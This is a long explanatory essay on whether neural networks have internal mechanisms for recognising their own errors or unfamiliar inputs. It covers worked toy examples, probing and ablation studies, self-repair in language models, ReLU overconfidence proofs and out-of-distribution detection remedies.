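# Do neural networks have any internal mechanism for recognising their own errors or outliers?

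## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplication and addition. The input may encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output is a list of scores for the possible answers. Engineers run the network on a large collection of examples, the training data, while an algorithm adjusts the network's multipliers until the right answer gets the highest score more often. The engineers do not write the rules that connect input to output. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are made this way, and so are the language models behind chatbots, which score every possible next piece of text.

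Networks of both kinds make mistakes, and they give some of their wrong answers very high scores. If something inside a network responds to those mistakes, or to inputs unlike the training data, a system could use that response to identify doubtful answers and withhold them. According to a common argument, the way networks compute makes such a response impossible. The argument has no canonical author, and people encounter it mostly in informal discussion, often in fragments. Judging it requires following a network's arithmetic at least once.

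### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network labels each animal cat or dog from two numbers, one for ear sharpness and one for snout length. (Real classifiers start from thousands of pixels.) One animal scores 2 for ears and 1 for snout.

The network computes in layers, which are groups of units that work at the same stage. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, which are set by training, and adds up the products. Units usually add a constant as well, called the bias, which is zero here. The unit's output, called its activation, is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For the inputs 2 and 1, a unit with weights 1 and −1 has an activation of 1×2 − 1×1 = 1, and its neighbour, with weights 0.5 and 1, has an activation of 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2.

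The final layer has one unit per label, and its sums are the logits, or raw scores. With weights 2 and 0.5, the cat logit is 2×1 + 0.5×2 = 3. With weights −1 and 1, the dog logit is −1×1 + 1×2 = 1. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The cat probability is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, and the dog probability is about 0.12. These softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left for "neither".

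A forward pass is one run through a network from input to output. Wolfram's *Deep Learning Methods*, an introductory text, describes the network as a graph with one-way connections and no loops, so anyone can compute the output "by simply following the edges".

### The argument in five steps

The full argument runs as follows.

1. Every input takes the same path through the layers, in the same order.
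2. No step on that path compares the input with the training data, or the output with the truth.
3. Recognising an error or an outlier requires such a step.
4. So the network has no internal mechanism for recognising errors or outliers.
5. So it will answer unfamiliar inputs as confidently as familiar ones.

The first two premises fit the cat-and-dog network exactly. The network would apply the same multiplications to a different animal, and the training animals affect the calculation only through the weights. People are also taught something close to premise 1 about language models. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts research on how networks work internally for non-experts, includes a quiz question about why a model generated a false statement. The answer marked correct is that the model predicted likely text "in the same way it produces true statements". This describes the procedure correctly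 but leaves open whether the activations differ between true and false statements.

Some experienced observers also see one-way computation as a severe limit. In a 2023 interview, posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the cognitive scientist said he was "completely surprised" that language models are all feed-forward, because he had not expected deep thinking to come out of such a design. He was not discussing error recognition, but his intuition was closely related, and it proved unreliable in that case.

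On premise 2, engineers can add the missing comparison. *How to know when machine learning does not know* (cleverhans, 2019) describes one method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. It takes the patterns a test input produces in the hidden layers and searches for similar patterns among the training examples with the predicted label. If it finds few, the prediction has little support. The standard forward pass does not include this search.

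The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which is much less obvious than the premises around it. A person can often tell a guess from a memory without looking the answer up. If a network's weights already contain a summary of the training data, the network might respond to unusual inputs without consulting the data again.

Versions of the conclusion, premise 4, appear in research as well as on forums. *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023) describes visual classifiers as programs that "do not embed clear failure modes" that an unknown distribution would trigger. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) collects a page of similar statements from papers and talks. One is Pearce's own, about the need for a network to become less certain on data unlike its training data: "There is no mechanism built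 into standard NNs to do this."

IvY (2026) makes the boldest claim about language models, arguing in an Effective Altruism Forum post that made-up and retrieved answers are "indistinguishable by any internal mechanism accessible during inference". The post offers a conjecture and five example prompts, which cannot establish a formal limit. In *Why LLMs have no architecture for "I don't know"*, Nessim makes a narrower argument that because softmax probabilities must add up to 1, a model that lacks a fact can signal this only by spreading probability over many words, which it also does when several answers are equally acceptable. Nessim calls the core claims conceptual and not empirically validated, and places the limit in the output layer. Earlier layers, Nessim grants, may distinguish the two cases, which gives up premise 4 as a claim about the whole network.

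The most vivid illustration of premise 5 is 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network*, a popular mathematics lesson about a small network that classifies about 96% of new handwritten digits correctly. Given random noise, the network confidently outputs a 5. The cat-and-dog network behaves similarly. With inputs of 20 and 10, ten times the earlier values, its logits are 30 and 10, which puts the probability of "cat" above 99.9999%. 3Blue1Brown explains the digit network's confidence differently from the argument, pointing out that training had shown it only clean, centred digits and had never rewarded it for being unsure. If training is the cause, a different training procedure might fix the problem without any change to the path.

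*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes the view that networks make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs as the "prevailing belief" in machine learning, but cites evidence against it. Premise 5 also does not strictly follow from premise 4. A network's confidence could drop on strange inputs as a side effect of the arithmetic, without any component devoted to noticing them. Lower confidence on strange inputs therefore refutes premise 5 but not premise 4.

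### An exchange on LessWrong

A 2022 thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, shows how the claim tends to come up. *Humans are very reliable agents* compares human drivers with machine learning systems and argues that benchmarks reward good average performance, while driving requires very good worst-case performance. Its example of an easy task is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits that the top models classify with about 99.9% accuracy.

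One commenter supposed that existing networks could do far better than that if they were allowed to say "I don't know" for the confusing 0.2% of digits. Another asked how, since getting a network to say this meaningfully was "very much cutting-edge research". The reply was that several approaches work relatively well, and that the easiest is to calibrate the network, so that its stated probabilities match more closely how often its answers are right, and then have it abstain whenever no digit reaches 90%. The second commenter accepted this for MNIST but was less convinced about complicated tasks, and asked whether anyone had tried training networks on noise and abstract shapes labelled as "garbage".

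The two were partly discussing different problems. A confusing digit is still the kind of input the network trained on, and the danger is that the network gives the wrong answer. Noise and abstract shapes aren't digits, so none of the ten answers is right. A method could handle confusing digits well and still fail on the shapes.

### Errors, outliers and unfamiliar inputs

An error is a wrong output. An unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution, comes from a different source or population than the training data. A network can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so there are four cases.

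| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A neatly written 7, read as 7 | A hasty 4, read as 9 |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A cartoon cat, labelled "cat" by a network that trained on photographs | An airplane, labelled "cat" by a network whose only labels are cat and dog |

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats detecting misclassified examples and detecting out-of-distribution examples as separate but related problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. The classifier may label the airplane with confidence if it happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

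The cartoon and the airplane are unfamiliar in different ways. The airplane is a new kind of object, which Li and colleagues call semantic shift, and the network has no correct label to give it. The cartoon shows a familiar kind of object under changed conditions (covariate shift), so the correct label stays the same. Noise in the image and a move from handwriting to type are other examples of changed conditions. Detecting a new kind of object also detects an error, because any label the network gives it is wrong. Under changed conditions the network may still be right, and a system that rejected everything unfamiliar would throw away the correct answer about the cartoon cat.

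An outlier differs greatly from most other inputs but may still come from the training distribution. A hairless cat is an outlier among cat photographs, but a large collection will contain a few. Li and colleagues likewise note that an outlier may sit in a sparse region of the training distribution even when no shift has occurred.

Language models fit the table less neatly because their training text is so broad that it is hard to say which questions are unfamiliar. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that an openly available model gave three different wrong dates when it was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Questions about birthdays are ordinary, so the input was familiar in form, but the model lacked the particular fact. In language models, "unfamiliar" therefore has to cover both strange text and ordinary text about little-known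 subjects, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Scoring a detector

Any proposed error signal has to separate wrong answers from right ones, and the usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

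AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC is not evidence that the scores are accurate as probabilities. It also applies only to the two groups being compared. A score that separates digits from photographs of clothing may do badly at separating the digits a network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

Premise 5 implies an AUROC of 0.5, because confidence cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs if the network is equally confident about both. Pearce and colleagues compared that prediction with published results for image classifiers and found values from 0.75 to 0.99 for plain softmax confidence, across a range of datasets and network designs. The unfamiliar images in these tests came from unrelated datasets and were not constructed to fool the network. For ordinary cases of that kind, premise 5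 is wrong if stated without qualification. The results do not refute premise 4, because Pearce and colleagues also remark that the separation happens without any obvious mechanism.

### Information that a network contains, uses or reports

To look for a mechanism, researchers have to examine the network's internals, most commonly with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input. They run the network on many questions, record the activations of one layer, mark each answer as right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark. A linear probe bases its prediction on a single weighted sum of the activations. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the network's answers are wrong.

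A network may contain information about an error or outlier without using it. Imagine a third unit in the cat-and-dog network whose activation rises whenever the picture is blurred, but whose weights into the final layer are both zero. A probe could detect the blur perfectly from this unit, but the unit would have no effect on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, warns of this kind of "leftover" information, which later computation doesn't use.

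A successful probe may also have learned something other than its intended target. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's work on truth probes that did poorly on negated statements. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. If every attempted probe fails, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that the information is absent.

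To find out whether a network uses the information it contains, researchers need a causal intervention, which means changing an activation and checking whether the output changes. In the small network, setting the activation of 2 to zero changes the logits from 3 and 1 to 2 and −1 and raises the probability of "cat" from 88% to 95%, so the output depends on that unit. Setting the blur unit to zero leaves the output unchanged. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probes, which test whether a property is present, from causal probes, which test how the model uses it.

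In large networks, probing and intervention do not always lead to the same conclusion. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies that altered or erased whatever a probe had found. One concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Another, which removed grammatical properties such as parts of speech from the activations, concluded that the model does not always use what a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly treats a probe result as a hypothesis that needs further testing, for instance by intervention.

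Evidence about error recognition therefore comes in three grades. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) draws a similar division for AI agents. A network contains information about its errors if someone could read it from the activations. It uses the information if the information shapes its behaviour. It reports the information if the information shapes its statements about itself, which a stock phrase such as "I may be wrong" does not show. The birthday answers were a failure of reporting, but they don't settle whether the model contained or used information about its errors. Three different dates in three attempts suggest that its probabilities were spread over many dates, a sign of ignorance that it did not report.

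An internal mechanism for recognising errors is a component whose activity tracks error or unfamiliarity and whose alteration changes behaviour in particular ways. Strengthening the component should make the network less confident, more inclined to abstain or quicker to correct itself, and weakening it should do the reverse. A change in behaviour alone isn't enough, because damage to almost any part of a network changes something. The component can be a pattern across many units, and it can arise without anyone designing it. The 90% rule from the LessWrong thread doesn't meet this definition, because the network produces the probability but a line of code outside it triggers the abstention.

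## Whether a fixed path through the layers rules out a check

Premise 1 is right about the order of the layers. In the cat-and-dog network, the hidden units run before the logits for every animal. But the arithmetic varies with the input, because a unit whose sum is negative outputs zero, and its weights then have no effect on the answer.

### How the calculation changes with the input

For an animal with ear score e = 2 and snout score s = 1, both hidden units are active. Multiplying out their weights gives a cat logit of 2.25e − 1.5s and a dog logit of −0.5e + 2s, or 3 and 1 as before. For an animal with e = 1 and s = 2, the unit with weights 1 and −1 has a sum of −1, so it outputs zero, and the formulas become 0.25e + 0.5s for cat and 0.5e + s for dog. Sharper ears therefore lower the dog logit for the first animal but raise it for the second.

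Engineers call this zeroing of negative sums ReLU (rectified linear unit) and write it relu(z). Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, describe the general case, in which each pattern of active and inactive units has its own linear formula that holds throughout a region of inputs. Two units allow at most four patterns, and each extra unit can double the number.

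Most language models also vary how much they draw on each earlier part of a text. These models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of ordinary units, which works on one token at a time. The attention step scores each earlier token and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into shares, which set how much each token contributes. Changing one word in the text could reverse the scores and therefore the shares. A transformer computes these shares afresh for each text, unlike the cat-and-dog network, where training fixes every multiplier.

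The resulting calculation is specific to the input, as Golden (2025) found in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden ran a text through a model, fixed the attention shares and other nonlinear quantities at the values the text had produced, and extracted the remaining linear map. At 32-bit precision, the map reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. A ReLU formula covers a region of similar inputs, but this map worked only for that exact text, so Golden had to compute a new one for every sequence.

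In mixture-of-experts models, even the weights differ from token to token. Each layer of this kind holds many alternative blocks, called experts. In the usual selection method, described in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a small linear router scores every expert from the token's activations, and only the few highest-scoring ones run. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), Qwen3 has 128 experts, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 and Kimi-K2 has 384. Two tokens can therefore go through the same layer and share hardly any of its weights.

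Routing also carries a weak signal that an input is unfamiliar. The router's selection has high entropy when it spreads probability widely across the experts. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) used this entropy to detect unfamiliar questions and reached an AUROC of 0.679 with a standard router. With a modified router that repeated its scoring with random variation, the researchers instead measured how much the scores varied and reached 0.786. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) combines router entropy with other internal measures in a trained classifier that detects made-up content. In both cases the researchers compute the warning outside the model, so the results show only what information the model contains.

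### A detector built by hand

A calculation can depend on its input without checking anything. According to premise 3, checking for outliers requires a comparison with the training data. If this means that no other kind of check is possible, a single counterexample refutes it, and a very small network is one.

Suppose every training input is a number x between −1 and 1. Positive numbers belong to class A and negative ones to class B, so let the logit for A be x and the logit for B be −x. Then add a third output, "unfamiliar", with the logit

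10(relu(x − 1) + relu(−x − 1)) − 5

For any x between −1 and 1, both relu terms are zero and the logit stays at −5. Beyond either end, one of the terms grows, and the logit rises by 10 for each unit x moves past that end.

| Input x | Logits (A, B, unfamiliar) | Probability of "unfamiliar" | Probability of A without the third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −5 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 18% | 95% |
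| 3 | 3, −3, 15 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Without the third output, the network would be more confident about the strange input 3 than about the ordinary input 0.5. The third output makes "unfamiliar" the top answer once x passes about 1.67.

This network is purely feedforward. One hidden layer of four units is enough, since x equals relu(x) − relu(−x), and every input goes through the same layers in the same order. The network never looks up a training example. The two extra units also pass the causal test for a mechanism, because setting them to zero at x = 3 cuts the probability of "unfamiliar" to 0.03% and changes the answer back to A. So premise 3 is false as a claim about what feedforward networks can do.

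The detector catches only outliers. At x = 0.05 the two classes are almost tied, so a mistake is more likely, but the unfamiliar logit is still −5. A feedforward network can also check for some errors. Suppose its early layers compute the same quantity by two separate routes, with results a and b. A later layer can compute relu(a − b) + relu(b − a), which is the size of the disagreement. If that is above zero, at least one result is wrong, and the network has detected this without access to the right answer. This check would miss any mistake that the two routes share.

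These examples show that such a detector can exist, but they are easy cases because someone who knew the range of the data chose the constants. If the training numbers had left a gap around zero, an input of zero would have been unfamiliar, and the detector would have missed it. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is far harder to describe for photographs with thousands of pixels.

### What the weights keep of the training data

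The constants 1 and −1 summarise the training data, and would be the same for a thousand training numbers or a million. They are enough to identify 3 as unusual, but not to determine whether 0.3 was in the training set. The weights of a real network hold a much richer summary, and large language models can reproduce some passages of their training text, but a standard forward pass still has no complete collection of examples to search.

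Some designs keep the training examples. Hein and colleagues describe a radial basis function network, whose logits are weighted sums with one term per training point. In the simplest form, each term is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the input and that point. The term is 0.99 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Far from all the training points, every logit approaches zero, so a two-class network gives each class a probability close to 50%. Premise 2 is false for this design because its forward pass consists of comparisons with the training data.

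The other half of premise 2, about the truth, holds much more widely. No design can compare an output with the right answer unless that answer is in the input or recoverable from the weights. People who doubt their own guesses are in the same position, and rely on evidence associated with being wrong, such as a second method giving a different result. Without comparing its output with the truth, a network can't be certain about its errors, but it could still detect many of them.

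### What training rewards

A better version of the argument is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for developing a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because it supplies no examples labelled "unfamiliar". This version doesn't claim that such a detector is impossible.

Training gives the toy network no reward for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Training computes a loss, which is high when the right label gets a low probability, and moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The two detector units output zero for every x between −1 and 1, so a small change to the multiplier 10 doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves both it and the constants inside the units unchanged. Only the −5 changes, because "unfamiliar" is never the right label and every training example pushes its logit down in proportion to the small probability it still has. If the −5 fell to −10, the detector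 would take over at about 2.2 instead of 1.67. Ordinary training would therefore make an existing detector slightly less sensitive, and the loss would not favour creating one.

Engineers can supply the missing reward by training networks to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues prove that ReLU networks become almost certain of their answers far from the training data. To counter this, the researchers filled half of each training batch with scrambled or random images and penalised confidence on them. The networks were still highly confident on some images close to the noise, so the researchers searched around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained on that. The networks became less confident on noise and on unrelated sets of real images, and their accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

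Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, built something close to the toy detector at full scale. They add an extra class and train it on a separate collection of outliers. The extra class's logit uses the squares of the last hidden layer's activations, with positive weights, while the ordinary logits use the activations themselves. Rashid and colleagues prove that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network far enough gives the extra class the highest logit, because the squared terms eventually exceed the ordinary logits.

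Training can produce abilities that it never directly rewards, which also weakens the argument. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. The larger model still gave the right next number half the time when 40% of the sequence was corrupt. Further training on half-corrupted sequences raised that tolerance to 90%, with almost no loss on intact ones. However, the model need not notice the corruption to recover from it. If the 6 is missing, the model can still infer the step from the other numbers.

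Garg and Beck's results on five pretrained language models are closer to detection. From the earliest layers, probes distinguished corrupted from clean prompts with an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00. Other probes, which read only the first layer's activations, predicted with an AUROC of about 0.78 whether the model would fail to answer correctly. That figure pools light and heavy corruption, so the probes may partly have measured how corrupted the prompt was. Pretrained models were also trained on plenty of misspelled and garbled text, so their training can't be called clean. Even so, the information appeared without anyone having to label text "corrupt". A usable signal can therefore develop as a by-product of learning something else, although the missing reward is still a good reason not to expect a dedicated detector.

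### Later layers that compensate for damage

Language models sometimes appear to repair themselves, which at first looks like the kind of mechanism the argument rules out. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with what it had produced for other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's original top answer.

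In one experiment, when an attention layer was disabled, a later attention layer could take over part of its work. Some late blocks that normally suppress the top answer also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which an earlier explanation had credited for this kind of recovery. Dropout randomly disables units during training, so the network learns to work without them.

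Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in several families of models. The models partly compensated for the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes overshot the original value. Rushing and Nanda estimated that perhaps 30% of this repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves everything else larger without any mechanism detecting the loss.

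Another part of the repair came from units that erase what earlier components write. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A researcher would record 0.7 of repair, although the later component has only stopped subtracting. Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally, but they ended by warning that much of the effect might be a by-product.

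*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether damage in general activates backup heads, using a well-studied case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 logits. Removing three heads that supply the name changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. For comparison, the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar harm. Their method identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94 when the original three heads were removed, but only 0.40 when the others were. The compensation depends on which heads are missing, so it is not a general alarm for damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports the same for an image model, where compensation depends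 on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant until the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this kind of description because deletion is all or nothing, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that has been responding in proportion all along. In four models judging statements true or false, they found the one or two neurons responsible for over half of each verdict, then gradually weakened and reversed those neurons' signal. Of 81 later components, 68 followed a straight line, 52 of them in the compensating direction, whereas a backup that switched on would have stayed level and then risen. Many of these components had been working against the correct verdict in the undamaged model, as in the example with 1 and 0.7. The main experiment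 covers a single task with one-word answers, but seven of the ten heads tested on the Mary and John task behaved the same way. For those heads at least, the release of an existing counterweight is a better explanation than a reaction to damage.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just before it added. The pattern emerges during training, and when the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes the unsuitable ones, which would be a kind of error correction inside a single pass. The reversals are most common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends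 heavily on context. The study does not connect the reversals with wrong answers.

Compensating for damage is therefore different from detecting an error. When one cable of a bridge snaps, the others carry more weight without any instrument registering the break. The Hydra experiments also measured support for the model's original answer, whatever it was. They used facts the model could recall correctly, but the same compensation would protect a wrong answer just as well. Self-repair does show that later layers respond to the particular output of earlier ones within the same pass, which any internal check would need. It also makes such a check harder to find, because researchers who disable a real error detector may see little change if other components compensate.

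### One pass and repeated passes

Within a forward pass, layer 20 can respond to a mistake in layer 10, but no layer can respond to the final output because none runs after it. An ordinary image classifier stops after that one pass.

Each pass of a language model produces probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In one of Golden's examples, a model that started from an empty prompt produced "The 201" in three passes, and later passes extended this to "The 2019-2020 season". The linear map for the opening position was different in each pass because the text had grown. The network itself has no loop, but the software creates one by making each pass's output part of the next pass's input. Hofstadter's description of language models as feed-forward fits a single pass but leaves out this loop.

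Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The pass that produced "Sydney" could not use its own final output as input. The next pass receives the whole sentence, and its attention steps can also draw on the activations at every earlier position, so the architecture allows the next words to be "no, Canberra". A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens goes through 3,200 layers in all, and every pass after the first can respond to what the model has already written.

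The same weights process the answer each time, so a model that never learned the capital will not learn it by rereading. Another pass helps most when an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, finding two factors of 391 takes some searching, but confirming that 17 × 23 = 391 takes one multiplication. The loop allows such a check but doesn't guarantee it, though experiments do find that language models evaluate answers they have already finished.

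## How confidence behaves far from the training data

Premise 5 implies that a network will answer unfamiliar inputs as confidently as familiar ones. Two results differ from this in opposite directions, and both hold because they concern different ways of being far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become almost certain of their answers far from the training data, which is even worse than premise 5 implies. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, reports that networks move towards a cautious default as inputs grow less familiar.

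### Why ReLU networks become certain

The proof uses the regions described earlier, each with its own linear formula for the logits. Multiplying an input x by a growing number a moves the point ax along a ray, an endless straight line that starts at zero and passes through x. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. Because the network has finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.

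In that last region, every logit is a linear function of a. The class whose logit has the largest slope eventually has the highest logit, and its margin over every other class grows linearly with a. Suppose there are two classes and this margin is 0.5a − 1. The probability of that class is then 1/(1 + e^−(0.5a − 1)), so scaling up the input without changing its proportions raises the probability from 0.5 at a = 2 to 0.982 at a = 10 and 0.9999 at a = 20.

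In symbols, let f_r(ax) be the logit of class r at the point ax. The theorem states that for almost every x, and for any ε > 0 however small, there are a number a and a class k for which

e^(f_k(ax)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(ax)) ≥ 1 − ε

The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope, since neither would outgrow the other. The theorem also assumes that no region has two classes with identical slopes in every direction. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

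A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, but this only moves the problem to larger values of a. With a temperature of 10, the lead in the example reaches 9 at a = 182 instead of a = 20. Rejecting inputs with confidence below a threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence on inputs this far from the training data is close to 1.

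### Images and transformers

The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't apply directly to images, so they tested whether something similar happens. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then moved every pixel value back into the valid range. Each network still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

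Valid images can therefore produce the effect, but these are unusual. Multiplying noise by 28 and capping the values sets about 96% of them to the maximum, which leaves an almost pure white picture.

Transformers are further from the theorem's conditions because their attention shares are not piecewise linear and many use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU. But smoothness alone does not stop outputs from growing far from the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network whose outputs kept growing on both sides of the training data, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side.

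Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form, limits the growth. It subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their spread. In the cat-and-dog network, the inputs 2 and 1 gave hidden activations of 1 and 2, and inputs ten times larger would give 10 and 20. Layer normalisation turns both pairs into −1 and 1. Rashid and colleagues point out that everything after such a step stays bounded, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, keeps the logits bounded only on the training data, so it gives no such guarantee.

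Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in idealised networks that are infinitely wide and fully trained, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps its output bounded for every input, on average over the random starting weights. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can give outputs of any size. When the researchers fitted small networks to simple curves, the standard networks continued the trend beyond the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

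A network with bounded outputs can still be very confident. A lead of 10 logits, for example, gives a probability of 99.995%. In the cat-and-dog example, normalisation would make the network exactly as confident about the giant animal as about the ordinary one, which is what premise 5 predicts. This kind of distance hardly arises in language models, because the numbers that represent each token come from a fixed table, so a user cannot submit a word at ten times its normal size.

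### Remedies for distant inputs

The radial basis function networks described earlier have the opposite guarantee. Let the term for each training point be e^(−γd²), so that γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that all K class probabilities lie within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Any input further than that from every training point gets a probability between 49% and 51% for each class. Hein and colleagues left finding a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks as an open problem.

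The researchers' own remedy, training on noise, is effective within the range of valid images. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 83% on plain noise and 100% on noise adjusted to make it as confident as possible. Training on plain noise reduced confidence on plain noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but confidence on adjusted noise was still 99%. Training on adjusted noise reduced both to between 10% and 11%.

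The benefit carried over to some real images. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects in a similar style. The theorem still applied, and scaling up noise still produced 99.9% confidence, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.

Another remedy is to add a "none of these" class, but if its logit grows linearly like the others, an ordinary class's logit can still grow fastest. Rashid and colleagues introduced a squared logit to avoid this. To test it, they multiplied random images by 10,000 and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network then accepted all the distant images as familiar. A network with an ordinary extra class accepted 20% on average, with large differences between training runs, and the squared version accepted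 none.

Rashid and colleagues also tested unfamiliar images with valid pixel values. The normal network accepted 51% of them, while networks with either kind of extra class accepted about 6%. A rival method, which fits bell-shaped distributions to the network's activations, rejected every distant image but accepted 38% of these more realistic ones. Rejecting enormous inputs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will reject a photograph of an unknown object.

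### Drift towards the best constant guess

Even the measurements by Hein and colleagues count against premise 5 for photographs of that kind. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on familiar photographs, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. Their digit network averaged 99% on digits and 46% on noise, so not every digit network is as confident about noise as the one in 3Blue1Brown's lesson, which labelled it a 5.

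Kang and colleagues looked for a general pattern behind such declines. They define the optimal constant solution as the output that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if a network had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier, this output assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%.

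They hypothesise that outputs move towards this guess as inputs grow less familiar. They tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks (the standard design for image classifiers) for images and a small transformer for text. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a separate simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could.

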